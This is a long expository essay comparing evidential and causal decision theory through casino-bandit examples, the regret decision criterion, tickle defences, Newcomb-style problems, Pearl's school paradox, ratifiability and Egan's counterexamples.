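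The value of 0.40 for machine 1 is correct for gamblers who were already inclined to play it. If all gamblers took the evidentialist's advice and played machine 1, those inclined to machine 2 would win only 30% of the time, and the overall average would be 0.35. But an evidentialist is supposed to use all her evidence, including what she knows about her inclination. The casino is therefore a stronger objection to careless use of the averages observed on the casino floor than to evidential decision theory.

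### The regret decision criterion

Bareinboim and colleagues imagine an oracle who stops a gambler just as she is about to pull an arm and asks whether she would do better to go through with it or to play the other machine. They propose that she answer with the *regret decision criterion*, which tells her to choose

argmaxₐ E[Yₐ | X = x]

Here X is her inclination, x is the machine she is about to play, a is any machine she might play, including x, and Yₐ is the payout she would get if she played a. The criterion selects the machine a with the highest expected payout among gamblers who share her inclination.

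With a full payout table, one can calculate the expectation in two steps. First, update the probabilities of the hidden states on the inclination. Then set the choice to a and average the payouts:

E[Yₐ | X = x] = Σₛ P(s | X = x) · u(a, s)

In Paradoxical Switching, being inclined to machine 1 raises the probability of the first and last columns to one half each and rules out the other two. The average for machine 2 is then 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.60, compared with 0.40 for machine 1, so the gambler should switch. (The paper's verbal explanation of the notation swaps the two machines, but its formulas are right.)

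When a differs from x, the expectation is *counterfactual* because it concerns what would happen if somebody about to play one machine played the other, which never happens while gamblers play as they please. Statisticians call this expectation the *effect of treatment on the treated*. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) defines it as the distribution of the outcome under one treatment among people who received another, and traces it to work by Heckman and Robb in the mid-1980s. Strictly speaking, the effect is the difference between that group's average outcomes under the two treatments. For gamblers inclined to machine 1 in Paradoxical Switching, playing machine 1 instead of machine 2 has an effect of 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20.

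*Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives two examples of questions that require this quantity. A patient who agreed to a painful dose of serum wonders whether he would have recovered on a lower one. An official who may close a job-training programme needs to know what its graduates would have earned without it. Comparing the patient or the graduates with the general population would not answer either question, because people who accept a treatment or enrol in a programme have particular needs and dispositions.

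The name of the criterion comes from this backward-looking use. Shpitser and Pearl describe the quantity as measuring whether somebody should regret an action before seeing its outcome. The gambler asks the same question while she can still change her mind, so X = x describes what she is about to do, whereas for the patient it describes what he has done. The two uses agree as long as the factors that produce her inclination are the same ones that would have produced her action if she had not stopped to think.

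*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* calls the rule the "counterfactual decision criterion" and distinguishes the *intended* action from the *realized* one. It also proves that an agent who follows the rule never does worse on average than one who always plays the best single arm. The reason is that

Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[Yₐ | X = x] ≥ maxₐ Σₓ P(x) · E[Yₐ | X = x]

The left side uses the best arm for each inclination, while the right side uses one arm for everybody. The two sides are 0.45 and 0.375 in Paradoxical Switching, and 0.45 and 0.30 in the Greedy Casino. (One of the book-length paper's worked examples gives the last figure as 0.15, but its table gives 0.3.) The two sides are equal if no confounder connects the inclination with the payout, or if the same arm is best for every inclination, even if there is a confounder.

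In both casinos, a gambler who knows only her inclination does as well as one who can also see the lights and knows whether she is drunk, because the other machine is better in all four columns. With different payouts, the best machine might depend on why she has the inclination, so knowing the inclination alone might not be enough to choose it.

### Getting the counterfactual average from two sets of records

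So far the calculations have relied on the executives' payout table, which gamblers don't have. But a gambler can also calculate the 0.45 by combining the floor records with the inspectors' results.

Suppose the inspectors send 200 random players to machine 2 of the Greedy Casino, and 60 of them win. About 100 of the 200 were going to play machine 2 anyway. The floor records show that such players win 15% of the time, so they account for about 15 of the wins. The other 45 wins must have come from the 100 players who were about to play machine 1, so players inclined to machine 1 win 45% of the time on machine 2.

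In general, let a and b be the only two arms. The average payout of a under random assignment is a weighted average over the two inclinations:

E[Y | do(a)] = E[Yₐ | X = a] · P(X = a) + E[Yₐ | X = b] · P(X = b)

One can replace E[Yₐ | X = a] with the observed average E[Y | X = a], because players who were going to choose a anyway get the same payout whether somebody assigns them to it or not. Solving for the remaining unknown gives the *two-arm formula*:

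E[Yₐ | X = b] = (E[Y | do(a)] − E[Y | X = a] · P(X = a)) / P(X = b)

For the Greedy Casino, this gives (0.3 − 0.15 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.45. For Paradoxical Switching, the result is (0.375 − 0.15 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.60 for players inclined to machine 1 who play machine 2, and (0.35 − 0.40 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.30 for players inclined to machine 2 who play machine 1.

Shpitser and Pearl note that this works whenever a treatment has only two values. In a reply to reviewers on the website of the machine-learning conference NIPS, Bareinboim and colleagues recall that Pearl first called the formula an "algebraic trick" and later a "triumph of counterfactual analysis". They add that he then derived from it a paradox about people who switch and then feel they should switch back. The formula requires impressively little. A gambler can use it without suspecting that drunkenness or blinking lights have anything to do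 with her chances.

The calculation requires that the inspectors' recruits and the people on the floor come from the same population. It also relies on the replacement step, which statisticians call *consistency*. The example in the NIPS reply is a drug. If somebody takes it and recovers, she would also have recovered if an experimenter had assigned her to take it. In the casino, consistency holds because the sensors detect drunkenness but not whether a player is there on the inspectors' orders. If the machines could detect the inspectors' recruits and paid them more, the calculation would give the wrong answer.

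### More than two machines

With more than two arms, subtraction no longer isolates the unknown average. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) extends the casino to four machines, with each combination of drunkenness and lights inclining the gambler to a different one. Whichever machine they play, gamblers win 20% of the time when they choose it themselves and 40% when it is assigned at random.

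The machines are numbered 1 to 4. A quarter of the players whom the investigator assigns to machine 1 were already inclined to it, and their win rate is 0.20. The overall win rate of the assigned players is 0.40, so the rates for the other three groups must add up to 1.40. In the payout table, these rates are 0.30 for players inclined to machine 2, 0.50 for machine 3 and 0.60 for machine 4. But the two sets of records give only the total, and would be the same if the three rates were in a different order.

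A gambler who avoids her first choice and picks one of the other three machines at random wins about 47% of the time. A gambler who knows the full table moves to the next machine in the sequence, or from machine 4 back to machine 1, and wins 60% of the time.

Forney and colleagues show that one can estimate the missing averages by randomizing within each inclination. An experimenter stops each player who is about to play a machine, notes which machine, and then assigns the player to one at random. Ordinary randomized trials discard the inclination, so their averages combine the groups. The same procedure works for a single agent who plays repeatedly and records her own inclinations.

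All this assumes that people can act against their inclinations. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) points out that overruling a patient's or a doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical, so in medicine the necessary data may not exist.

### Is the criterion evidential or causal?

The regret decision criterion looks evidential because it treats the agent's own intention as evidence. In the NIPS reply, Bareinboim and colleagues describe an agent who acts to maximize reward "conditioned on that intention as evidence". *Compliance-Aware Bandits* writes the expected reward as E[R | A = a, inclination], where R is the reward and A the action. This is an ordinary conditional expectation that conditions on the act, as Jeffrey's definition of desirability does.

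The regret criterion is causal expected utility for an agent who has updated her beliefs on her inclination. The evidential weights, P(s | a), change from arm to arm, while the causal weights, P(s), do not. The regret criterion uses P(s | X = x), which depends on what the gambler was inclined to do but is the same for every arm she considers. A causal theorist has no objection to this updating, since the agent's inclination is not the act she is choosing.

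Suppose the agent in the preceding section's bonus problem knows her inclination. Arm 2 pays 10 more than arm 1 in both states, so its expected payout is 10 higher under any weights that are the same for both arms. The criterion therefore recommends arm 2 whatever her inclination indicates about the jackpot, while the evidential calculation with r = 0.8 recommended arm 1. The same reasoning leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

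A clinical example from Park and Lee has nearly the same structure. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. The oldest patients would not recover on either treatment. With one choice of the example's free parameter, 37.5% of the younger patients recover on treatment 1, and 50% would recover on treatment 0. Treatment 1 therefore looks better in the clinic's records, where 37.5% of patients recover on it and none recover on treatment 0, but a randomized trial would show recovery rates of 40% on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. The regret criterion favors treatment 0 for the younger patients and ranks the two equally for the oldest, so knowing what the doctor was about to prescribe never makes treatment 1 the better choice. The inclination matters in the two casinos because neither machine is better for everybody.

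The notation in *Compliance-Aware Bandits* can still be right. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* explains that if the final choice depends on the hidden state only through the inclination, conditioning on the inclination blocks the back-door path from the choice to the payout. The choice then gives no further information about the hidden state, so P(s | x, a) equals P(s | x). An evidentialist who knows her inclination then calculates the same averages as a causal theorist who knows hers, and both switch machines.

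The conditional and counterfactual averages can differ if whether a gambler switches depends on the hidden state in some other way. Suppose that in the Greedy Casino only sober gamblers ever go against their inclinations. Among those inclined to machine 1, the ones who switch are all sober and win 50% of the time on machine 2, while the ones who stay are all drunk and win 20% of the time on machine 1. These win rates are the ordinary conditional averages. The counterfactual averages are still 45% for machine 2 and 15% for machine 1, because they cover everybody with that inclination. Both pairs favour switching here, but with other payouts they could favour different machines. Newcomb's predictor could create the same kind of discrepancy if he allows for people who abandon their first inclination.

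## What changes when the agent knows her own inclination

A fact the agent knows *screens off* her choice from her predisposition when, given that fact, the choice carries no further information about the predisposition. With t for the known fact, the condition is

P(s | a, t) = P(s | t)

for every state s and every arm a. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives a fanciful example. Suppose the agent's little finger tickles if the predictor has put the million in the box and not otherwise. Once she has checked her finger, taking one box tells her nothing more about the million, so she may as well take the extra thousand. The tickle needn't be a perfect sign. If 80% of the people who feel it have a million waiting, it still screens off the choice, provided the figure is 80% among both the one-boxers and the two-boxers who feel it.

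When the agent knows her inclination t, the evidential and causal theories both assign each arm a the value Σₛ P(s | t) · u(a, s), and the news part is zero.

### The examples with the inclination known

Suppose that in the bonus problem, 80% of the agents inclined to each arm were predisposed to that arm, and that whether an agent then follows her inclination has nothing to do with her predisposition. The expected payouts are:

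| | Inclined to arm 1 | Inclined to arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls arm 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Pulls arm 2 | 90 | 30 |

An agent who knows her inclination knows which column she is in, and arm 2 pays 10 more than arm 1 in both. The earlier evidential calculation compared 80 with 30, the payouts for two agents who have different inclinations and follow them. Neither agent can move to the other's column by changing arms. So the evidentialist now chooses arm 2, as the causal theorist does, even if she was inclined to arm 1.

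The kitten problem works the same way. If an agent who notices she is fond of cats has an 80% chance of being infected whether or not she pets the kitten, petting it is worth −7 and leaving it alone −8. In the Greedy Casino, a gambler who knew her inclination should also switch machines, according to both theories.

The sure-payout problem is different. Suppose 80% of agents inclined to the risky arm were predisposed to it, but only 20% of those inclined to the sure arm were predisposed to the risky one. The risky arm is then worth 80 to the first group and 20 to the second, compared with a sure 40. Under both theories, each agent should therefore follow her inclination. Under the matching fixed offer, with a prior of 0.3, the sure arm was better for everyone. So screening off makes the two theories agree, but it doesn't always restore the fixed-offer ranking.

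### Partial screening off

The inclination often accounts for only part of the correlation. In the bonus problem, 80% of agents inclined to arm 1 have the jackpot. If one in five of these agents switches to arm 2, those who stay may have the jackpot more often than those who switch.

| Jackpot among those who stay | Jackpot among those who switch | V(arm 1) | V(arm 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 90 |
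| 81% | 76% | 81 | 86 |
| 82% | 72% | 82 | 82 |
| 85% | 60% | 85 | 70 |

The causal values are 80 and 90 in every row. The evidential values match them only in the top row, where screening off is complete, but the two theories also recommend the same arm in the row below. As before, the evidentialist takes the bonus if the *gap*, the probability of the jackpot given arm 1 minus its probability given arm 2, is smaller than b/M, which is 0.1 here.

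In Newcomb's problem, b/M is only 0.001. This low threshold makes one-boxing easy to defend, but it also means that an evidentialist who wants to two-box has to know herself well enough to remove almost all of the correlation.

### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) that a rational agent always has a suitable fact to go by, namely her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call a proposition that describes those beliefs and desires a *metatickle*, and Eells's argument the *tickle defence* of evidential decision theory. He claimed that the theory, properly applied, gives the same advice as causal decision theory even in the supposed counterexamples.

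Take the gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Eells assumes that it can make a rational agent smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires in light of which smoking is the best act. He also assumes that she believes this and knows what her beliefs and desires are. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning in steps. Write T for the metatickle. Given T, the gene makes no further difference to whether she smokes:

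P(smokes | T, gene) = P(smokes | T, no gene)

Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so given T, smoking is no evidence of the gene:

P(gene | T, smokes) = P(gene | T, doesn't smoke)

Smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the gene. Given T, it is no longer evidence of cancer, so the risk of cancer gives the agent no reason to abstain.

The last step requires the common cause to account for the whole correlation between its two effects, which is called a *conjunctive fork*. Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defended the evidential theory without this assumption. The defence also assumes that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and rational deliberation, and that she knows this. This assumption is harder to give up, and *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists it first among the key ideas of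 the defence. A gene that changed her rule for choosing would be a problem. Khan reports that Eells thought a rational agent would expect whatever made her rational, such as her training, to overwhelm any such influence.

Jeffrey's version of the argument doesn't mention common causes. Early in deliberation, an agent's possible acts are evidence about the state of the world. But she acts on the beliefs and desires she has when deliberation ends, and by then she knows what she has decided. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he argued, a prisoner who knows her own decision learns little more about the other prisoner's choice by acting on that decision.

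### Can deliberation get her there?

Huttegger complains that Eells and Jeffrey were rather cavalier about how the agent learns her own inclination. Brian Skyrms had raised the problem in 1982 with a model of deliberation as a feedback loop. The agent starts with some probability of choosing each act. Those probabilities are evidence about the world, which affects how good each act looks and therefore how likely she is to choose it.

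In the bonus problem, let p be the agent's current probability of pulling arm 2. It rises while arm 2 has the higher evidential value and falls while arm 1 does. If the gap stayed at 0.6, arm 1 would always have the higher evidential value and p would fall to zero. Skyrms represented the tickle defence by assuming that the gap shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act.

Suppose the gap is 2.4p(1 − p), which is 0.6 when she is evenly divided and 0 when she is certain. The arms then have equal evidential value at p ≈ 0.04 and p ≈ 0.96. An agent who begins undecided drifts towards arm 1 until p is about 0.04 and stays there. If she became any surer of arm 1, the gap would be so small that arm 2 would look better, and p would rise again. In Newcomb's problem, as Skyrms put it, such an agent is nearly sure about taking one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".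 Only an agent who was already more than about 96% sure of pulling arm 2 ends up certain of it.

Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to act, so she avoids staying undecided. Huttegger objects that neither haste nor procrastination is part of the agent's preferences, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. It is also unclear why urgency should push her towards taking two boxes instead of one.

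Skyrms let the gap close only as the agent became certain of an act, but Huttegger lets it close as deliberation goes on, whichever act she is leaning towards. The two conditional probabilities move towards each other, and once they are equal they stay equal. In the bonus problem, the agent may lean towards arm 1 at first. When the gap reaches 0.1, the arms look equally good to her, but she is still learning about herself, so the gap keeps shrinking and she turns towards arm 2, eventually becoming certain of pulling it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent always ends up two-boxing, although what she finally believes about the million depends on further details.

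This explains how an agent could escape Skyrms's trap. An agent who still expects to learn something relevant can reasonably keep thinking when two options look equally good. But Huttegger assumes that the gap closes, so the model can't be used to show that it will.

He acknowledges that it sometimes won't, because deliberation can cycle without settling and a predictor may know things about the agent's decision-making that she can't discover by reflection. He describes an agent as acting *with integrity* if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses. The reconciliation applies to agents who expect to act with integrity. It can work even when the gap doesn't close completely, since the agent only has to get below the threshold.

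### When neither option dominates

In Newcomb's problem and the bonus problem, removing the correlation settles the choice because one option is better in every state. Sobel (1986) had already argued in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* that the defence fails where neither option dominates, even if deliberation removes the correlation.

Sobel imagines somebody at the cinema who badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too briefly for her to notice, if and only if there is some to buy. She is also nearly sure that she will go to the lobby only if the signal influences her, so going would be strong evidence that there is popcorn. Sobel thinks she should obviously stay in her seat. But going has the higher evidential expected utility from the start, and each time she recalculates, she becomes surer that she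 will go and therefore surer that there is popcorn. She is already convinced that there is popcorn by the time going stops being further evidence of it.

An evidentialist can object that the agent should notice she is going to the lobby because of her own calculation, not because of the signal. That seems right for the subliminal signal. The objection doesn't help with a variant Sobel mentions, in which the manager reliably predicts whether she will come and stocks popcorn accordingly, since he may have predicted her calculation too.

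The sure-payout problem has a similar structure. The agent begins with a 0.3 probability of being predisposed to the risky arm. This probability is 0.8 given that she pulls the risky arm and 0.2 given that she doesn't. Suppose that deliberation moves the two conditional probabilities towards each other at the same speed. They meet at 0.5, so the risky arm is worth 50, which is more than the sure 40, and she pulls it. A causal theorist who still gives the predisposition a probability of 0.3 values the risky arm at 30 and takes the sure 40. They disagree even though neither of them any longer treats the choice as evidence of the predisposition.

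Khan explains when this can happen using the *plane of indifference*, which contains all the combinations of conditional probabilities, for any p, at which the two acts have equal evidential value. In the bonus problem, these are the combinations with a gap of 0.1. Whatever route a process takes to close a larger gap, the gap has to pass through 0.1 on the way to zero, and arm 2 is better once it falls below 0.1.

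Khan's example of a problem where the route does matter is Death in Damascus. Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who is good at predicting where she will be, is waiting in one of the two cities. Surviving is worth 10, dying 0, and fleeing costs 1. Staying and fleeing have equal evidential value when

P(Death in Aleppo | stays) + P(Death in Aleppo | flees) = 0.9

If the two probabilities move towards each other at equal speed, their sum doesn't change, and Tereza never crosses the plane. Suppose Death is right 99% of the time. The probabilities begin at 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1, so she stays in Damascus. One deliberative version of causal decision theory instead has her use a chance device that sends her to Aleppo with probability 0.474. Khan shows that evidential deliberation would match this only if she had started at exactly the right point, or if the probabilities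 moved at unequal speeds and she arrived there.

Khan concludes that the metatickle approach has so far failed to reconcile the two theories. This is a fair verdict on Eells's claim that they always agree, but it doesn't affect Newcomb's problem or the bonus problem. Causal theorists also disagree with each other about what Tereza should do, so the fact that her choice differs from what one of them recommends doesn't show that she has chosen badly.

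### What introspection may miss

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he wanted decision theory to advise partly rational agents too. Such an agent may be influenced by something other than her beliefs and desires, or may not be able to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are. In a passage that Sobel quotes, Eells admitted that a decision theory should ideally apply to "less sophisticated agents".

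Huttegger replies that the causal theory is demanding too, since it requires an agent to weigh every relevant hypothesis about what causes what. He argues that theories should be compared by how each performs for an agent who can follow it. He also borrows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's point that if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about one's beliefs, so an agent needn't be able to put her self-knowledge into words. This helps with an agent who can't articulate her desires, but not with a gene that affects her choice without going through her desires. In that case, the evidentialist has to fall back on treating her choice as evidence.

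A different difficulty arises if the predictor foresaw that the agent would override her inclination, because knowing the inclination then doesn't screen off her choice from the prediction. Jeffrey would answer that she should look instead at her state of mind at the end of deliberation. That works if she can learn nothing from the prediction that she can't learn from her final beliefs and desires.

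*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a LessWrong essay, gives a less conciliatory answer. It describes a perfect predictor who announces that everybody who presses button A has a gene for a long life and everybody who presses button B has a gene for an early death. If the predictor is right about everybody, an agent's reasoning must be correlated with her gene, and so must any further thoughts about that reasoning. She therefore can't argue that pressing A is no evidence about her gene because her reasoning, and not the gene, explains the choice. The essay recommends pressing A. An evidentialist of this kind doesn't need the tickle defence, because she is happy to one-box.

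### Whose records apply to her?

Even good statistics may come from people unlike the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Soda* (2010) illustrates this. Participants in a trial drink one of two sodas, without knowing which, and then choose an ice cream. One soda causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. Anyone who drank the soda that causes the desire for chocolate gets $1,000,000, and anyone who chooses vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. If 90% of people choose the flavour that matches their soda and the sodas are equally common, choosing chocolate has an evidential value of $900,000 and choosing vanilla $101,000.

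According to the essay, the right choice depends on what earlier participants knew. If they had never heard of the connection, they followed their cravings. Someone who knows about it and chooses by calculation then belongs to a different *reference class*, the group whose frequencies she should apply to herself, so even an evidentialist should take vanilla. But if earlier participants knew everything she knows, reasoned about it as she does, and still chose the matching flavour 90% of the time, their records apply to her and she should take chocolate.

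She may be unsure which group she belongs to. Let w be her probability that the records apply to her, and suppose that otherwise her choice is no evidence about the soda. The two probabilities of having drunk the chocolate soda then differ by 0.8w. Chocolate has the higher evidential value if 0.8w is more than 0.001, or w > 1/800. In the bonus problem, where the difference is 0.6w and the threshold is 0.1, w must be more than 1/6.

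A commenter on the essay objects that a strong correlation suggests most participants did not follow a decision theory they had adopted before drinking, since their choices would then not have depended on the soda. The essay's author replies that the soda might influence which decision theory seems convincing. This is possible but far-fetched, and someone who had settled on a decision theory the day before could rule it out for herself. Still, with a million dollars at stake, she would have to be about 99.9% sure that the records didn't apply to her before the evidential formula favoured vanilla.

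### Coin Flip Creation

Treutlein (2017), in *Did EDT get it right all along?*, defends one-boxing even in "medical" Newcomb problems, where a physical cause such as a gene produces the correlation and nobody simulates the agent's reasoning. He accepts that an agent who notices a tickle loses what he calls "evidential power", because her choice no longer gives her new evidence about her health. But if she hasn't noticed a tickle, he thinks she should use the evidence her choice provides.

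Treutlein designed his example so that the agent has no tickle to notice. A perfectly reliable being called Omega flips a coin and then creates her. If the coin lands heads, Omega makes her someone who will one-box in this problem and puts a million in the opaque box. If it lands tails, Omega makes her a two-boxer and leaves the box empty. The coin may have determined her decision theory, which is the kind of influence Eells had to exclude. One-boxing would show that the coin landed heads, so Treutlein recommends it. He also recommends it when the link is less reliable, provided the correlation is strong enough, and he sees no structural difference between this problem and the smoking cases.

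One commenter imagines that Omega creates three heads children and three tails children, then gives three teachers of rival decision theories one child of each kind. Every teacher ends up with one pupil who gets a million and one who gets only a thousand, so the theory they teach makes no difference. Treutlein answers that if the lessons could change the pupils' choices, the correlation would disappear, and that if they couldn't, Omega could have arranged for the tails children to find the evidential teacher unconvincing.

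*No, EDT Did Not Get It Right All Along* (2022) argues that this isn't a proper decision problem, because the coin has already fixed the agent's decision procedure. Treutlein had anticipated the complaint that the agent has no choice, answering that physics determines everybody's choices, including those in Newcomb's problem. According to the 2022 paper, the cases differ because the predictor in Newcomb's problem may have simulated the agent's decision procedure, so it makes sense to ask which procedure one would want to have. In Coin Flip Creation, the procedure has no influence on the coin.

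The objection is convincing if the coin fully determines the agent's choice, since advising her is then pointless. If the coin is less reliable, some agents are free to follow advice, but their one-boxing is not evidence of heads. An evidentialist who can't tell whether she is free should still one-box if the overall correlation between one-boxing and heads is strong enough. If she knows she is free, she should take the extra thousand.

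## When a recommendation changes the evidence it rests on

In the Greedy Casino, a gambler triples her chance of winning by switching from the machine she was about to play to the other one. But once she decides to switch, she is about to play the other machine, and gamblers about to play that one also do better by switching. It is then unclear whether she should switch back. *The Curse of Free-will and the Paradox of Inevitable Regret* (Pearl, 2010) raises this puzzle with an example about two schools.

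Experimenters randomly assign 100 students to school A and 100 to school B. Another 200 students choose for themselves, and 100 go to each school. After a year, all of them take the same state exam. At each school, half of the assigned students pass, and all of the students who chose the school fail.

Pearl offers the possible explanation that school A neglects mathematics and school B neglects history, while the exam requires both. Students who pick the school that suits their strengths then never learn the subject they are weak in.

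Suppose Joe has just chosen A. If he is a typical student, he has no chance of passing at A but would be certain to pass at B, since the two-arm formula for B gives (0.5 − 0 × 0.5)/0.5 = 1. The students who passed after being assigned to B must be the ones who would have chosen A.

Now suppose that all students see these results before choosing. Joe decides to go to B instead. But this seems to make him a B-choosing student, and B-choosing students would have done better at A. If he switches back to A, the results favor B again. He expects to regret either choice, so he might as well toss a coin.

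### Which students does Joe resemble?

Pearl's resolution depends on whether Joe is *exchangeable* with the students in the study, meaning that they are the right reference class for him. Those students chose by comparing each school's programme with their own goals and personalities. A student who also takes the study into account chooses differently, so the study's results may not apply to him.

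Pearl considers this only a step towards a resolution, because Joe might dismiss the data and trust his own knack for exams. If all the other students had the same attitude, Joe is like them after all and will fail wherever he goes. But then he isn't torn between the schools, because he ignores the figures that would make him hesitate. Anyone who is torn has accepted the figures, which makes him unlike the students they describe. Pearl therefore tells Joe to switch if he was about to choose A. Pearl says we don't know whether Joe should switch after realizing how futile his choices seem, because the realization may make him a special case.

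We get a firmer answer if we distinguish Joe's inclination from his final choice. Nobody in the study changed their mind, so the data on students who chose B only describe students who were *inclined* to B. Joe was inclined to A, even if he enrols at B. If Pearl's explanation of the results is right, Joe is good at history and weak at mathematics, and changing schools doesn't reverse this. He should switch once and stay. The paradox arises from treating him as one of the students inclined to B when only his choice has changed.

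This answer would fail if the students in the study had reasoned as Joe does. If they all knew about the paradox, changed their minds as often as they liked, and still failed at whichever school they ended up in, failure would be correlated with the final choice, and Joe's first inclination might be no evidence of where he would fail. It is hard to see how a talent for history could produce this pattern, but a predictor could if he foresaw where each student would end up and arranged for that school to teach the wrong syllabus. In that case, Pearl's caution would be justified, and Joe would have a real problem.

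### Ratifiability

A choice is *ratifiable* if it is still best once the agent takes into account that she has made it. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, takes the definition from Jeffrey's work of 1983. Arm a is ratifiable if, for every other arm b,

Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | a) · u(b, s)

The left side is the evidential expected utility of a. The right side is the expected utility of b under the beliefs she has when she chooses a. Both sides use the same probabilities, unlike the evidential comparison of a and b.

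In the bonus problem, arm 2 looks better by 10 whichever arm the agent has settled on, so it is the only ratifiable choice. The same goes for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. (Ratifiability also matters for learning algorithms, which can settle only on ratifiable policies.)

The result is different in the sure-payout problem. The sure arm pays 40, and the risky arm pays 100 to an agent who was predisposed to it and nothing to anyone else. If the agent assigns probability q to having been predisposed to the risky arm, that arm's causal value is 100q, so the causal theory recommends it when q is above 0.4. But what should q be? The table gives the expected payouts for an agent who has settled on one of the arms.

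| | Sure arm | Risky arm, r = 0.8 | Risky arm, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on the sure arm | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Settles on the risky arm | 40 | 80 | 20 |

With r = 0.8, both arms are ratifiable. An agent who settles on the sure arm thinks the risky arm would probably have paid nothing, and its expected payout of 20 is less than the sure arm's 40. An agent who settles on the risky arm expects 80 from it, which is more than 40. Each choice is *self-reinforcing* because making it strengthens the case for it.

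The causal recommendation then depends on what the agent expects to do. Let p be her probability of pulling the risky arm, and suppose that the reliability stays fixed while she deliberates. Then

q = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

and q reaches 0.4 when p is one third. An agent who starts at p = 1/6 has q = 0.3, as in the original version of the problem. The sure arm looks better to her, so she becomes more confident of pulling it, which makes the risky arm look worse still. Another agent starts at p = 1/2, has q = 0.5, and talks herself into the risky arm in the same way. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, call this feature of a theory *decision dependence*: what an agent ought to do, given her beliefs, can depend on what she believes she will do.

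A causal theorist can say that the two agents should act differently because they disagree about whether the machine will pay. That is a good answer if each has evidence about what sort of person she is. It is less convincing if their initial values of p were guesses, because two agents with the same information about the machines would then pull different arms just because they guessed differently. The evidential values stay at 80 and 40 throughout.

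Setting r to 0.2 reverses the correlation, as would happen if a technician mostly filled the risky machine for players he expected to leave it alone. An agent who settles on the risky arm now thinks it is worth 20 and prefers the sure 40. If she settles on the sure arm, she thinks the risky one is worth 80. Neither choice is ratifiable, and both are *self-undermining*, or self-frustrating in Hare and Hedden's term. Joe's problem has this structure too, if his final choice is what indicates which school would suit him.

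### Egan's counterexamples

Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, argued that self-undermining choices refute the causal theory. In his Psychopath Button case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

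Wedgwood gives the case numbers. Pressing is worth −90 if Paul is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't, and not pressing is worth 0. If Paul thinks there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath, the causal value of pressing is

0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10 = 5

and the causal theory seems to tell him to press. But anyone who presses is almost certainly a psychopath and is about to kill himself.

In Egan's other main example, Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She has trained at the shooting range and thinks she would probably hit. But a brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it. As long as Mary thinks she is unlikely to shoot, she thinks she is unlikely to have the lesion, so the causal value of shooting is positive. Egan reports that some people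 don't find it obvious that Mary should hold her fire, but nearly everyone agrees about Paul.

He concludes that the causal theory endorses a policy of doing what one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. He compares following this policy to trying to escape an infallible oracle's prediction. Somebody who learns from such an oracle that a rabid dog will bite her should get vaccinated and put on thick clothes rather than try to prevent the bite by poisoning the neighbours' dogs.

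Under the evidential theory, Paul should not press and Mary should not shoot, but Egan still rejects it. The theory also implies that people should give up smoking if a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, which he thinks is plainly irrational. He writes that he has no third theory to offer.

Requiring choices to be ratifiable doesn't help Paul. If he settles on pressing, he expects −90 and would rather have refrained. If he settles on refraining, he becomes confident that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing looks worth 10. Wedgwood rejects the requirement because it would leave Paul with no rational choice, although refraining is clearly rational.

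*Push the Button* (2022) disputes the intuition. It argues that if the intuition is right about this sort of case, then preferences in another case must be intransitive, so someone could prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. The article rejects that result and concludes that the causal theory stands. This is a serious problem for Egan's side, though people who are certain that Paul shouldn't press may re-examine transitivity.

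### Joyce's reply

Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, denies that the theory recommends that Mary shoot. In his version of Murder Lesion, one person in five has the lesion. Of those with it, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, only 10% shoot, and they always hit. Missing is worth −30, hitting 10 and refraining 0.

An agent who knows only this gives herself a 24% chance of shooting and a 20% chance of having the lesion. Shooting then has a causal value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, which is better than 0. Egan would say that the causal theory therefore recommends shooting. Joyce replies that the agent hasn't finished deliberating. Learning that shooting looks like her best option makes her more likely to shoot, and therefore more likely to have the lesion.

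Joyce compares the agent with a blackjack player who can look at her face-down card for free. Without looking, the player can work out that taking another card has the higher expected payoff, but she would be foolish to act on that figure. He holds that an agent should always *evaluate* her options by her current beliefs, but should *act* on the evaluation only if those beliefs include all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause. That evidence includes what she has learned about her own preferences.

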